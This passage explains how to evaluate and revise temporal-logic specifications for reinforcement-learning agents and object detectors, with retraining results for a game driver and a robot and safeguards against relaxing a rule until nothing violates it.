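For each rule, the regulator reports the share of runs that satisfy it, the average and worst robustness, and the average robustness of the failed runs. The regulator can give important rules more weight in an overall score. The procedure recommends general improvement if violations are frequent or severe, and a search for rare cases if the worst violation is much worse than the average one.

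The team tried it on a driver in the video game Mario Kart and on a small wheeled robot, both trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. After the first evaluation, the designers changed the rewards, for example by increasing the penalties for speeding and leaving the track.

| Rule | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|
| Game: speed always below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
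| Game: back on the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Game: no acceleration until a sharp turn is over | 87% | 95% |
| Robot: a sharp turn ends within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
| Robot: goal reached within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

The average gain is 39.5 percentage points. (The paper gives 43.8, which matches a caption that lists the gain for the robot's sharp turns as 53 points instead of 27.) Some of the robot's gain may come from extra training. The team describes the original robot as under-trained. They trained it for a few hundred more episodes with the new rewards, but did not train another with the old rewards for comparison.

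The results for staying on the track also show a gap in the procedure. After retraining, one run in a hundred still failed, and its robustness of −19 was as bad as that of the earlier failures. Because it was the only failure, the worst and average violations were equal, so the test for rare cases did not flag it. A regulator should check the worst run for every rule, whatever the average is.

For an object detector, the designer would change the training data instead of the rewards, as Kang and colleagues did when they retrained a detector on frames with flickering boxes. Separating the roles is useful here too, because someone whose detector has just failed a test should not be the only person who decides whether the test was fair.

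### Safeguards against weakening a rule until it passes

Each of the revisions above can be reasonable on its own, but a long series of them can still leave a specification that nothing violates. Four habits make this less likely.

Before revising a formula, a team should set aside some recordings for testing the final version. The split should be by drive, since neighbouring frames are too similar to count as new evidence. Arizona State University reports that the relaxed cyclist rule holds on the recording that prompted the change, as any successful relaxation would. The held-out set also has to be large enough. If a new formula wrongly fails on 5 per cent of drives, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 held-out drives include no such failure. It takes 59 drives to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If the team uses a held-out result to revise the formula again, it needs new drives for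 the next test, because the old ones are no longer independent evidence.

Every revision also needs a test for vacuous satisfaction. To find out whether a rule of the form "A implies B" ever applied, an engineer can replace B with "false":

```
always ( confidence2 > 0.7 implies false )
```

If this holds, the condition never occurred and a pass is no evidence that the detector behaves correctly when it does. On track 2 it fails, so the rule did apply. Other parts of a formula can be tested the same way. Replacing the pedestrian alternative in the relaxed cyclist rule with "false" changes the result in frames 2, 3 and 4, so the rule relied on the alternative in three of the five later frames, which is far too often if it was meant for rare errors. It is also useful to count how often a rule applies before and after a revision, as the drop from 15 checks to four in requirement 4 shows.

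Old failures are too valuable to throw away. When a team has confirmed a failure, it can store the short trace together with the verdict that a correct formula should give, and run every later version of the formula on the collection. Suppose the team had collected these four traces, with correct identity numbers, before revising requirement 4, and had decided that a fall of more than 10 per cent from any earlier score matters:

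| Stored trace | Correct verdict | Original formula | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: 0.88, 0.88, 0.89, 0.92, 0.91, 0.92 | pass | pass | pass |
| Cyclist: 0.75, 0.57 | fail | fail | fail |
| Pedestrian: 0.72, 0.80, 0.68 | fail | fail | pass |
| Invented car: 0.7, 0.9, 0.64 | fail | fail | pass |

From the last two rows, the team would have seen immediately what it was giving up with the revision, and it could still have accepted the revision knowingly. The team should store the images along with the traces. A retrained detector will produce different numbers, so the team will need to run it on those images to check whether it still makes the old mistake.

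Finally, each change needs a written reason more specific than "the formula failed." A useful entry includes the recording and frame, the cause of the violation, the old and new formulas, the stored traces whose verdict changed, and the assumption that makes the change acceptable. For the cyclist rule, the entry would include the assumption that the motion predictor tolerates changes between cyclist and pedestrian. If another team later replaces the predictor, it can search for that assumption to find the rule that depends on it.
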